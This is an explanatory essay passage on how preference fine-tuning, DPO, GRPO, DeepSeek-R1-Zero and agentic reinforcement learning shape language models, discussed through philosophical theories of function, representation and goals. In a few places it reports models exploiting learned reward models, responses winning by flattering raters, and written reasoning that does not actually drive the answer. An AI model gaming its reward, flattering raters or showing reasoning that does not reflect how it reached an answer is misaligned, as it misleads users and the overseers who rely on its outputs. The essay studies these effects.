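Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap between two rewards. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a prediction of the rater's choice that needs only the language model and a copy of the starting model. Developers then adjust the language model to make the recorded choices probable:

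loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

y_w is the response that won, y_l the one that lost, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In the two-answer example, the optimal policy gives a gap of 0.37 − (−0.63) = 1, which is the difference between the rewards that produced it. It would fit raters who preferred the second answer 73 per cent of the time.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses, each measured relative to the starting model. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the losing one declines proportionally more. The probability they lose goes to other responses, which nobody has judged. If a pair has only one recorded choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the penalty for leaving the starting model no longer sets a definite stopping point.

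Developers now combine these techniques. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute ran DPO after instruction tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged many of the preference pairs. DeepSeek kept separate reward models for R1, released in January 2025.

### Learning from one's own outputs

The two procedures have the same optimum in theory, but a model's states have different histories under each. In the reinforcement learning version, each update depends on the score of a response the model has just written. Suppose some state led the model to acknowledge the user's stress before giving advice, and this raised the score. The update strengthens the state's influence because of what the state led the model to write, just as food strengthened the link between the rat's brain state and pressing the lever.

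When developers run DPO on stored pairs of responses, the model generates no text during training. Software passes both responses through the network, compares the probabilities the network assigns to them, and adjusts the weights. If people or other models wrote both responses, the update may change how the model writes later, but it doesn't depend on the effects of anything the model wrote. Training can still preserve an internal state because of its effect, which is to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. But pretraining preserves states for much the same reason.

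Making a sentence more probable is arguably the first step in writing it, so a state that DPO strengthens does seem to have the function of producing such sentences. It's harder to see how the state could have the function of winning approval. On the historical account, at least some past approval must have resulted from what the state did, and none has when the responses being compared came from other writers.

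The choice of algorithm doesn't settle this, though, because developers often collect the pairs from the model they are about to train. Tülu 3's preference data mixed its own responses with those of other models. When the model's own response wins, a state that helped produce it contributed to the judgement that later strengthened that state. If developers repeat the process with new responses from the updated model, the training history looks much like that of reinforcement learning with long gaps between updates.

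Reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses that feedback indirectly. A reward model, usually with fixed weights, scores the responses that the language model writes during this stage, so the immediate effect of a good response is a number computed from its text. Nobody reads most of these responses. The reward model was trained on judgements that people made earlier, about other responses. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were of responses from models that OpenAI had trained only by imitation. Reinforcement learning therefore selects the language model's states for their effects on the reward model, and human approval affects this selection only through how the reward model was trained.

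### Accuracy as a connection to the world

A stand-in for human approval could still connect a model to something outside the text if people approved of responses because they were true. Whether it can is part of a debate about how a system that has only handled text could represent anything else. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the problem with Bender and Koller's thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts one speaker off and replies in their place. Its replies about coconuts may be suitable, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" to one.

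*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models can do better than the octopus seems to. The final version, published in February 2026, gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

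Testimony can satisfy the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it because they learned of it from others whose knowledge goes back to the substance itself. A language model's information about uranium comes through a similar chain. Williams objects that people constantly use words for things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the appearance of a word is a poor sign that the thing is there. But Coelho Mollo and Millière need only the patterns in what people write to carry information about what uranium is like, which is a weaker requirement than the word "uranium" indicating uranium nearby.

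The second condition is harder to meet, since a language model's most obvious function is to predict the next token, and its success at that depends only on text. The paper's main argument is that preference fine-tuning adds a further function. In its example, judges compare pairs of responses solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and developers then train the model on these comparisons with DPO. The training favours internal states that help the model produce the accurate response. Accuracy depends on the world, so these states acquire success conditions outside language. The argument doesn't require the model to be very accurate, since a state can have a function and often fail to perform it. It applies only to subjects on which the judges attended to accuracy.

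Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that functions acquired in training are directed at the world in the way a teleosemanticist requires. He also finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model represents the world, since it is a fairly marginal procedure and isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and representing something are separate matters. Many simple animals have states that represent things, and a very capable system might have none. Their reply seems right, and the premise that fine-tuning is marginal has also become less secure. In a post about the published paper, they observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

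On a historical account of representation, two networks with identical weights can differ in what their states represent if only one of them went through preference fine-tuning. Evidence about what a model represents therefore has to include how developers trained it, as well as what is inside it.

Pretraining alone may sometimes be enough for a model to form internal descriptions of the world. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that encode which player holds each square. When the researchers altered one of these states, as if a piece had changed sides, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. If pretraining can also produce such states outside board games, preference fine-tuning may often just teach the model a new use for descriptions it already has.

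### From accurate descriptions to goals

The states in this argument are descriptive, but they are useful only if something in the network uses their information to produce an accurate response. The argument therefore also suggests that whatever guides the choice of words has a directive function, which is to produce a true answer.

The detective who followed the shopper had a goal of this kind: keeping his list accurate. His success depended on what was in the shopper's basket, but he only had to change his list. Similarly, the success of a model whose job is to answer accurately would depend on the world, but the model would only have to change its own text. This is a goal in a limited sense, but it is more than a habit of using certain phrases, because whether "Canberra" is right depends on the question, and the model might reach the right answer by recalling it, calculating it or looking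 it up.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness, the other usual standards in preference fine-tuning, also depend on the world. A helpful response has to help users do what they are really trying to do, and a harmless one has to avoid bad consequences. If training selected for these effects themselves, it would produce goals much more like the shopper's, because success would require something to happen in the user's life.

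One obstacle is that the effects of the advice come too late to influence the rater's choice. Canberra was already the capital of Australia when the rater compared two answers about it, so that fact could influence the choice. But the rater chooses between pieces of advice today, and the presentation is tomorrow, so whether the advice works can't explain why training strengthened the states that led to it. The rater's expectation that the advice would work can explain this. That expectation may well be sound, because people have learned from many past presentations that rehearsal helps, so past successes of similar advice have some influence on the training. But training selects for advice that people believe to be helpful, and it would select just as strongly for a new kind of advice that people wrongly expected to help. Ratings given at the end of a whole conversation can reflect some of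 the consequences, if the user has had time to try the advice.

The difference between selecting for an effect and selecting for text that seems likely to have it is easier to see in robots. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models trained on images, language and sequences of movements together. They suggest that some states in these models persist because they help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way", which describes a directive function. Connecting a model to a robot isn't enough to give its states such a function. In an earlier system, SayCan, a language model broke spoken instructions into steps for a robot, but its developers never trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's actions gave the model's states no new functions.

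### Facts and raters' beliefs

Even the argument about accuracy depends on the facts explaining raters' choices. A rater can only compare an answer with what they believe or can find out. If a rater wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will prefer the answer "Sydney", and the update will weaken whatever led the model to write "Canberra". The fact affects the update only by affecting what the rater believes.

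*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) uses teleosemantics to argue that the internal states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs expressed in texts and raters' judgements. On this view, a state that helps the model answer "Canberra" represents what people believe Australia's capital to be. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) reaches a similar position from a different philosophical tradition, arguing that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

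Whether preference fine-tuning favours true answers or shared misconceptions depends on why raters hold their beliefs. Suppose each rater has an independent 80 per cent chance of knowing the answer to a question and always prefers the response that agrees with them. The reward model will then score the accurate response higher by log(80/20), or about 1.4. The individual mistakes partly cancel, while most of the choices have the same cause, which is the fact itself. If 80 per cent of raters instead share the same misconception, the reward model will score the false answer higher by the same margin.

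A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can use this to explain the failures as well as the successes. A sentence is true or false before anyone approves of it. If people usually approved of the model's sentences on some subject because they were true, then producing true sentences would be the more immediate effect of the states responsible, and so what Papineau calls their specific function. Winning approval would be a further function. The states that lead the model to repeat a common misconception couldn't have the function of producing truths on that subject, because people never approved of their output for being true.

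This seems the best answer to the argument from belief, but it makes the result uneven. When raters look up a date or run a calculation, the facts affect which response they prefer. When they compare two fluent summaries of a book they haven't read, they choose mostly by how plausible the summaries sound, and sometimes a response wins by flattering the reader. A single model could therefore have some states whose function is to get things right and others whose function is to sound right, depending on what its raters could check.

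### Whether the connection is borrowed

Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (May 2026) raises an objection that would hold even if raters were always right. It compares a language model with a frog. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so the world corrects its states, and the animal that represents the fly is also the one that needs to eat it. A language model is selected against a standard set by the raters' contact with the world, not its own. The raters judge text by criteria such as factual accuracy, but only a number expressing that judgement enters the model. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters and has none of its own.

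An animal can still acquire functions when the standard it is trained to meet comes from someone else. A trainer teaches a guide dog to stop at kerbs by rewarding it when it stops. The dog isn't hit by a car when it fails to stop during training, so the danger of traffic affects the training only through what the trainer knows. It still seems natural to say that the dog has learned to stop at kerbs, and that it makes a mistake if it walks into the road while the trainer is looking away. If that is right, a standard can come from a judge and still apply when the judge isn't checking.

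Unlike the dog, which can see the kerb, a text-only model can't see anything. Cojocariu stresses this difference. The frog's detector stops firing if the fly disappears, but a model's states follow the text about a thing and may miss a change in the thing itself. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. It keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, because nobody has yet written the texts that would change its associations.

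The natural reply is to compare this with testimony. Someone on Earth who had read only old books about Mars would also have outdated beliefs, but those beliefs would still be about Mars. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from animals because they depend entirely on other people's reports. A person who learns about uranium from a book has already seen and handled other metals, and Cojocariu holds that such direct contact must come first. The disagreement is then about whether anything can be represented through testimony alone. Both positions rely on theories of function developed for animals, which never face that situation.

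The Martian example raises a different difficulty for goals, because testimony gives a model information but doesn't feed back the results of what the model writes. Raters on Earth might reasonably prefer the reply that recommends fresh air, and training would strengthen the states that produced it. The effect on a settler who followed the advice would change those states only if somebody reported it and developers used the report in further training. In the usual setup, with single responses and a fixed reward model, the score is the only consequence of a response that affects training.

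## Outcome-based reinforcement learning: what automatic checks select for

Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a program and keeps most of the procedure the same. For example, a model might be asked to find the positive whole number n that makes n⁴ + 289 a perfect square. The answer is 12, because 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145². A program can score thousands of attempts by comparing them with this answer, and an attempt that concludes n is 11 gets no reward, however persuasive its argument.

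### One training step

The model first writes a group of, say, eight attempts at the same problem. One attempt might call the square m² and factor 289 as (m − n²)(m + n²). Another might try whole numbers in turn until one works, and others might make arithmetic errors. The verifier extracts the final number from each attempt and compares it with 12. If two attempts match, they get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

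Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns these rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

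Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If p is the share of attempts that pass, each pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single pass among eight attempts gets +2.65. If seven pass, each of them gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65. A group provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same reward, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

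The last part of the step changes the weights. GRPO maximises the average, over all the attempts and their tokens, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Before any adjustment ρ equals 1, and the first term has the same gradient as the policy-gradient rule. The clipping limits how much one batch of attempts can do. Once a token from a passing attempt has become 1 + ε times as likely as it was, making it likelier still earns nothing more. The second term is the familiar penalty for leaving a reference model.

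GRPO, like some other algorithms, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a page of useless algebra before the factoring of 289 would also get +1.73. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a learned model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage depends on the scores of the steps that end at or after it. According to *VeriGate* (2026), an outcome reward is hard to exploit if the verifier is trustworthy, but it gives no direct information about which steps helped. Step scores do give this information, but they come from a learned model that can be biased or exploited.

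GRPO does not require a verifier. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model instead. Training with 64 attempts per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside R1, is the best-known demonstration of what verifiers can do on their own. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, describes both models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual imitation stage. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

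The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to format, mainly enclosing the reasoning in a pair of tags. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models here because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy went from about 55 to 90 per cent.

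The responses also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and the model rechecked its own work more often. DeepSeek asked three experts to choose words that signal reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became far more common after step 8,000. In one much-quoted response, an intermediate version of the model works on an equation with nested square roots, writes "wait" three times, announces an "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation.

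DeepSeek took this to show that a model with the right incentives can develop sophisticated strategies by itself. This would be an important result for the question about goals, because training rewarded only the outcome, and the model seemed to have found ways to reach it that nobody had taught it.

Longer responses contain more of most words, so a rising count of words like "wait" doesn't by itself show a greater tendency to reflect. DeepSeek also reports doubling the maximum response length at step 8,200, around the time "wait" became common. Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The *DeepSeekMath* version of GRPO averages each attempt's contribution over its tokens, so it discourages each token in a failed 10,000-token attempt a tenth as much as each token in a failed 1,000-token attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* prints the objective without this averaging, so the averaging may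 not have affected R1-Zero.

### Where the self-checking came from

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 MATH problems. The base model already wrote things like "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but the behaviour did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. It probably came from the pretraining data. The published version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data, but found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that the base model had seen a significant amount of written-out reasoning.

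Other training runs looked more like DeepSeek's original account. *SRPO* (2025) reports that its model did little checking or reflection early in reinforcement learning and showed clear signs of both later, and interprets this as the model adapting to its task.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of where the habit comes from, tracks the word "wait" in 18 models made by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 models the word stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not take its place. The one exception wrote things like "Wait, there's a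 discrepancy here" about once every 3,400 tokens.

Most of the models that Kou and colleagues traced picked up the word from training data. The Allen Institute's OLMo-3 hardly used it after the main stage of pretraining, but used it about four times per thousand tokens after the next stage, whose data included examples of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to nearly 13 per thousand.

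An inherited word can still acquire a new function, as a penguin's wings did, if its effect on the score explains why training made it more common. In a relevant test, Kou and colleagues gave a model either a correct partial solution or the same solution with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of such words distinguished errors from correct steps better than before, but the model also used them more often in general, including when nothing was wrong. The improvement is what we would expect if training had reinforced these words because they help catch mistakes. The false alarms suggest that this wasn't the only cause of the increase. A different training recipe applied to the same base model produced no increase.

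A model can substitute its answer back into the equation without saying that it is checking, so words are an imperfect guide to behaviour. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to identify backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and enumeration of cases in responses. However, Kou and colleagues found that an automated judge could reverse the trend that human annotators saw. It is fairly clear that reinforcement learning can greatly improve accuracy without visible signs of self-checking, and that those signs usually originate before it. How far the underlying abilities also come from pretraining is a separate question about what changes inside the network.

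### Whether reasoning steps are means to the answer

Even if a model inherited its way of reasoning, outcome-based training might keep each step because it helps to produce the right answer. In theory it should do so on average. Suppose a line of reasoning c ends in the right answer with probability s(c), while the model's attempts as a whole succeed with probability p. In a large group of attempts, the expected advantage of c is approximately

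(s(c) − p) / √(p(1 − p))

This is positive if c does better than the model's average and negative if it does worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers also rewards sound reasoning, and it tracks the correctness of the reasoning and the answer separately. Suppose half of a model's attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the other half reason badly and reach it 30 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 60 per cent. Sound attempts have an expected advantage of +0.61 and unsound ones −0.61, so training favours sound reasoning. However, a quarter of the attempts that pass are unsound, and each of these gets the same positive advantage as a sound attempt that passes.

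Training can also favour guessing over a sound method. If the model usually makes mistakes in long calculations, the sound method might succeed 20 per cent of the time and a guess based on similar problems 40 per cent. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses this difficulty mathematically and concludes that what the model learns depends on the structure of the problem and on the base model. If the base model is poor, correct steps may not lead to correct answers often enough for the model to learn them.

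A method can also do well even if the written steps contribute nothing. The model might work out the answer inside the network as it reads the question, then write reasoning that has no influence on the answer. Training would reinforce this text along with the answer, and useless text isn't penalized when only accuracy earns reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that intermediate steps matter only if they help the model choose actions that lead to success, and that a long answer doesn't guarantee they do.

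Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is their score for causal importance. A score near zero means the answer was settled before the model wrote any reasoning.

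Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle whose answers a program can check. The causal importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They then trained the model again to answer without writing any reasoning. This worked about as well as training with reasoning on puzzles where the reasoning had ended up both uninfluential and too vague for another model to follow, with an average difference of around five percentage points in final accuracy. On the other puzzles, training with reasoning did better by 18 points.

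So the written steps helped produce the answer on some tasks and were by-products on others. When the model learned to find where two lines in a triangle meet, it wrote out slopes and equations and used them. When it learned to rotate and crop grids of numbers, its accuracy rose while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. The model may still have had a state whose function was to produce the right grid, but that state could have operated within the network without appearing in the text, so the text isn't evidence for or against it.

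The causal importance of reasoning rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose by 62 points, and competition problems are hard to solve without writing anything down, so its reasoning may have mattered more than the small model's. However, R1-Zero is over two hundred times larger, and competition problems differ from puzzles.

Outcome-based training can select only from what the model already writes. If the model's reasoning on a puzzle was causally important before training, it tended to be so afterward. Yu and colleagues took eight of the puzzles with scores near zero and first trained the model to imitate a few reasoning traces from a stronger model, leaving out the answers. With 64 traces, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without them, and final accuracy was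 also higher. Useful reasoning steps existed for these puzzles, but the model hadn't learned them through outcome-based training alone.

Steps within a single response also differ in how much they affect the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests each step by slightly changing the numbers in it and checking whether the answer changes. It calls steps that make little difference "decorative". *Thought Anchors* (2025), which describes its own work as preliminary, finds that some sentences have an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning and on the answer. Kou and colleagues review further results, which are mixed. When a model reflects after reaching an answer, it mostly confirms that answer, and preventing the model from writing words like "wait" reduces accuracy only slightly. But turning points in the text do occur where measurements of the network's internal activity indicate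 a change of belief.

### How far a check reaches into the world

A reasoning step that is a means to the answer takes its direction from the answer, so it matters what the verifier counts as success. Checks differ in how much passing depends on things other than the model's text.

| Check | What the program examines | What a pass depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Format rule | Whether tags surround the reasoning | The response alone |
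| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | The response and the stored answer |
| Test suite | What the model's code does when it runs | The code's behaviour on the chosen inputs |
| Environment check | Files, a database or a website after the model has acted | What the model changed there |

R1-Zero's format reward depends only on the text the model produces, so an internal state whose function is to produce the required tags is like one whose function is to produce the word "certainly", in that both functions concern only text.

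DeepSeek's training questions included 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, all marked against stored answers. The simplest check compares the model's answer with the stored one character by character. Better checks treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, but a correct answer in the wrong place or format can still fail.

There is a good argument that a correct answer is still a condition in the world. Whether 12 solves the equation doesn't depend on the model or on which answer raters prefer. A state whose function is to find the solution can therefore fail however fluent the writing is. Success depends on more than the text, whether or not numbers are part of the world, which is an old dispute about mathematics.

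The argument against this view is that nothing has to happen for the answer to be correct. 12 solved the equation before anyone asked about it, and the model can only match its text to that fact, as the detective's task is to keep an accurate list. The fact influences training only through the answer key. If whoever prepared the key wrote 11 by mistake, training would reinforce 11 just as strongly, much as raters who share a misconception would reinforce "Sydney".

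A theorem is a harder case, because a proof doesn't exist until someone produces it. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof, can serve as verifiers. (DeepSeek left proofs out of its training because their correctness is hard to determine, but this applies mainly to proofs in ordinary prose.) The new proof is still text that the model wrote, just as a computer program or a contract is text, but it is a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones, whereas the word "certainly" fulfils its purpose whatever else is true. Proving a theorem therefore seems to be a real achievement with conditions beyond the model's choice of words, but it makes little difference to anything outside the page.

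A test suite runs the model's code, and the score depends on what the computer then does. If the code fails because it takes too long on a large input, its actual running time explains why training weakened the states that produced it. Reward models and answer keys don't provide this kind of feedback, because they assess the text without using it for anything.

The consequences are still small, confined to an isolated computer and to inputs that somebody chose. For 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated tests. DeepSeek discarded invalid tests by checking them against solutions known to be correct, then kept those that exposed faults in solutions known to be wrong. A program that passes these tests behaves like programs people had already accepted, at least on the tested inputs. DeepSeek's 8,000 bug-fixing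 tasks were closer to ordinary work, since they came from real problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For these, the model being trained had to correct the faulty code so that all of its tests passed.

An environment check reaches further because it examines the result of the model's actions, such as whether a booking now exists in a database. As with the shopper, the attempt fails if the booking isn't there, however well the model describes it. *DeepSeek-R1* ends with the possibility of checks that reach further still, in which chemical or biological reagents would confirm a model's results in the physical world.

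Checks that cover more of the intended outcome tend to take longer. DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt was too slow, and R1 improved much less at software engineering than at mathematics. Much of the early success of outcome-based training therefore came from checks in the upper half of the table, especially answer keys.

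### The same short episode

In this single-answer form, outcome-based training has as short a horizon as ordinary preference fine-tuning. R1-Zero itself wrote everything between the prompt and the final answer. Its responses could run to 65,536 tokens, so the final score might reinforce a choice made tens of thousands of tokens earlier, but a preference-trained model can also write long responses.

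Preference-based rewards can also leave intermediate steps unrewarded, as the mixed final round of R1's training shows. In the last 400 steps of that round, GRPO used verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. Training could therefore select a step of reasoning about how to comfort a nervous speaker as a means to a highly rated summary, just as it could select a factorisation as a means to 12.

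The cases differ in what decides success. A network trained on earlier preferences scores the comforting reply (for R1, these were DeepSeek-V3's judgements of pairs of responses). The equation is checked against a stored answer, and a program is checked by running it. These differences affect what a state's job could be about, but they don't lengthen the episode. The tests run after the model has finished writing its code, so a failure changes the model's weights but gives it no chance to read the error message and repair that program.

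## Acting over many steps and learning from the result

A failed test can lower a model's score and also produce an error message that the surrounding software adds to the model's input. The model can then read the message and try again, so its action at one step affects its input at the next. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning to exploit such effects distinguishes systems with goals from systems that merely have functions.

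### Learning what an action leads to

The argument starts from Dretske's theory of action. In his example, a rat learns to press a lever for food when a light is on. An internal state comes to cause the pressing partly because that state correlates with the light. Dretske holds that this also makes the pressing an action and the rat an agent.

Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. Its developers trained it by supervised learning, showing it labeled pictures and adjusting its weights to make the correct labels more probable. It acquired patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas, and training linked those patterns to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. Its function is to classify pictures, much as the heart's is to pump blood,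 but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

DQN, a DeepMind system from 2015, learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score, without being told the correct moves. Its moves also affected what it saw next, whereas AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. A move that earns no points may still be the only way to reach a position where points are available.

DQN handled this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move it adjusted the estimate in proportion to

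R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to treasure worth 10 points. Once the system has learned that taking the treasure is worth 10, the adjustment for opening the door becomes 0 + 10γ − 0. The estimated value of opening the door rises, and later the value of walking to the door rises too.

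On Butlin's "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback over episodes of interaction with an environment. An agent has goals in the sense that it performs actions because they contribute to later reward.

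Whether a system is an agent in this sense depends on how it was trained. If someone trained a second network to imitate DQN's moves by supervised learning, it might play just as well, but it wouldn't be an agent, because the consequences of its moves had no influence on its training. DQN would remain an agent even if its developers froze its weights, since its training would still explain its moves. Pretrained language models, like AlexNet, are not agents, because their predictions during pretraining don't affect the next word of the document.

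Some systems that learn from reward also fail the test. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a system repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which one yields the most reward. Its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so it can't use them to influence its later inputs. Butlin concludes that systems built for these problems are generally not agents.

### Reading the file first

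Suppose a model has to fix a bug. It can guess the fix at once, which works 30 per cent of the time, or read the file first and then write a fix, which works 80 per cent of the time. Reading the file repairs nothing and earns no reward. If the model tries each approach equally often, the average reward is 0.55, so a passing attempt has an advantage of +0.45 and a failing one −0.55. The average advantage of the attempts that begin with reading is

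0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × (−0.55) = +0.25

and the average for guesses is −0.25. Training makes reading more common because of what it makes possible later.

The algorithm doesn't need to represent that reading reveals the file's contents, because it uses only the final rewards. Butlin accepts that this can be enough. He discusses Monte Carlo control, an older method that runs complete episodes, records the total reward that follows each action in each state, and increasingly selects actions with higher averages. These totals depend on where each action leads, so the method is sensitive to instrumental value. The same reasoning applies to the policy-gradient methods that developers use for language models.

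A judge comparing only the first replies may prefer the one that contains a plausible patch to the one that says the model will open the file, because the patch looks more like an answer. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for chatbots. Users usually want a direct answer, but a chatbot that lacks the necessary information might do better to ask for details. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot uses that response.

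An experienced programmer judging the replies might well prefer the one that opens the file. Training would then favour reading the file, but only because the programmer already knew that reading helps. If the file-reading tool broke and returned blank pages, the programmer's preference would stay the same until somebody told them, whereas rewards for working fixes would soon stop favouring reading. Like the network that imitates DQN, a model trained on the programmer's preference does the right thing because another learner found out what works.

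The right next step also depends on what the model reads. One file may contain a misspelled name and another a wrong formula, and the model earns the reward only if it makes the edit that file needs. This favours states that can bring about the same result through different behaviours, a property called state-behaviour decouplability. It doesn't guarantee them, because a large enough collection of separate habits, one for each kind of bug, could earn the same reward.

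### How developers train agents

In the AI industry, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual setup. The model receives a query. At each turn it writes some reasoning, takes an action, such as calling a search engine, and receives an observation, such as the search results. Its input for the next turn is the query and everything that has happened so far. When it gives a final answer, the entire episode receives a reward of 1 or 0. Developers can train the model with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, by treating each episode as one attempt.

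In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) distinguish actions that acquire information, such as reading a file, from actions that change the environment, such as editing one. Imitation can teach a model to do both, but they argue that it mostly teaches fixed patterns, which leave the model poorly prepared for errors that weren't in the examples. They cite ToolRL, a project that applied reinforcement learning to base models without giving them examples of tool use to imitate. The resulting models corrected their own faulty code, adjusted how often they called tools and combined several tools on harder tasks.

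Even in a long episode, the reward may not depend on what happened in the environment. It does for a coding agent when a program runs tests on the files the agent leaves behind. But a research agent might search the web for 50 turns and then earn its reward because its last line matches a stored answer. It has learned from the results of its searches, but it still succeeds by producing the right text.

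### Assigning credit in long episodes

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit for rewards, reports that agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one reported set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Plain GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same advantage. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins the episode, dozens of sensible actions after it get the same penalty.

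Sharing credit equally can still work on average, but small effects are hard to detect. In the bug example, about six attempts of each kind are enough for the difference between reading and guessing to be twice its standard error, a common rule for telling a real difference from chance. If an action raised the success rate only from 0.50 to 0.52, meeting the same rule would take about 5,000 attempts with the action and 5,000 without it. Many choices in a 64-turn episode probably matter no more than that. Training may therefore fail to strengthen states with small useful effects. On the historical account of function, those states would then have no function from this training, even though they help.

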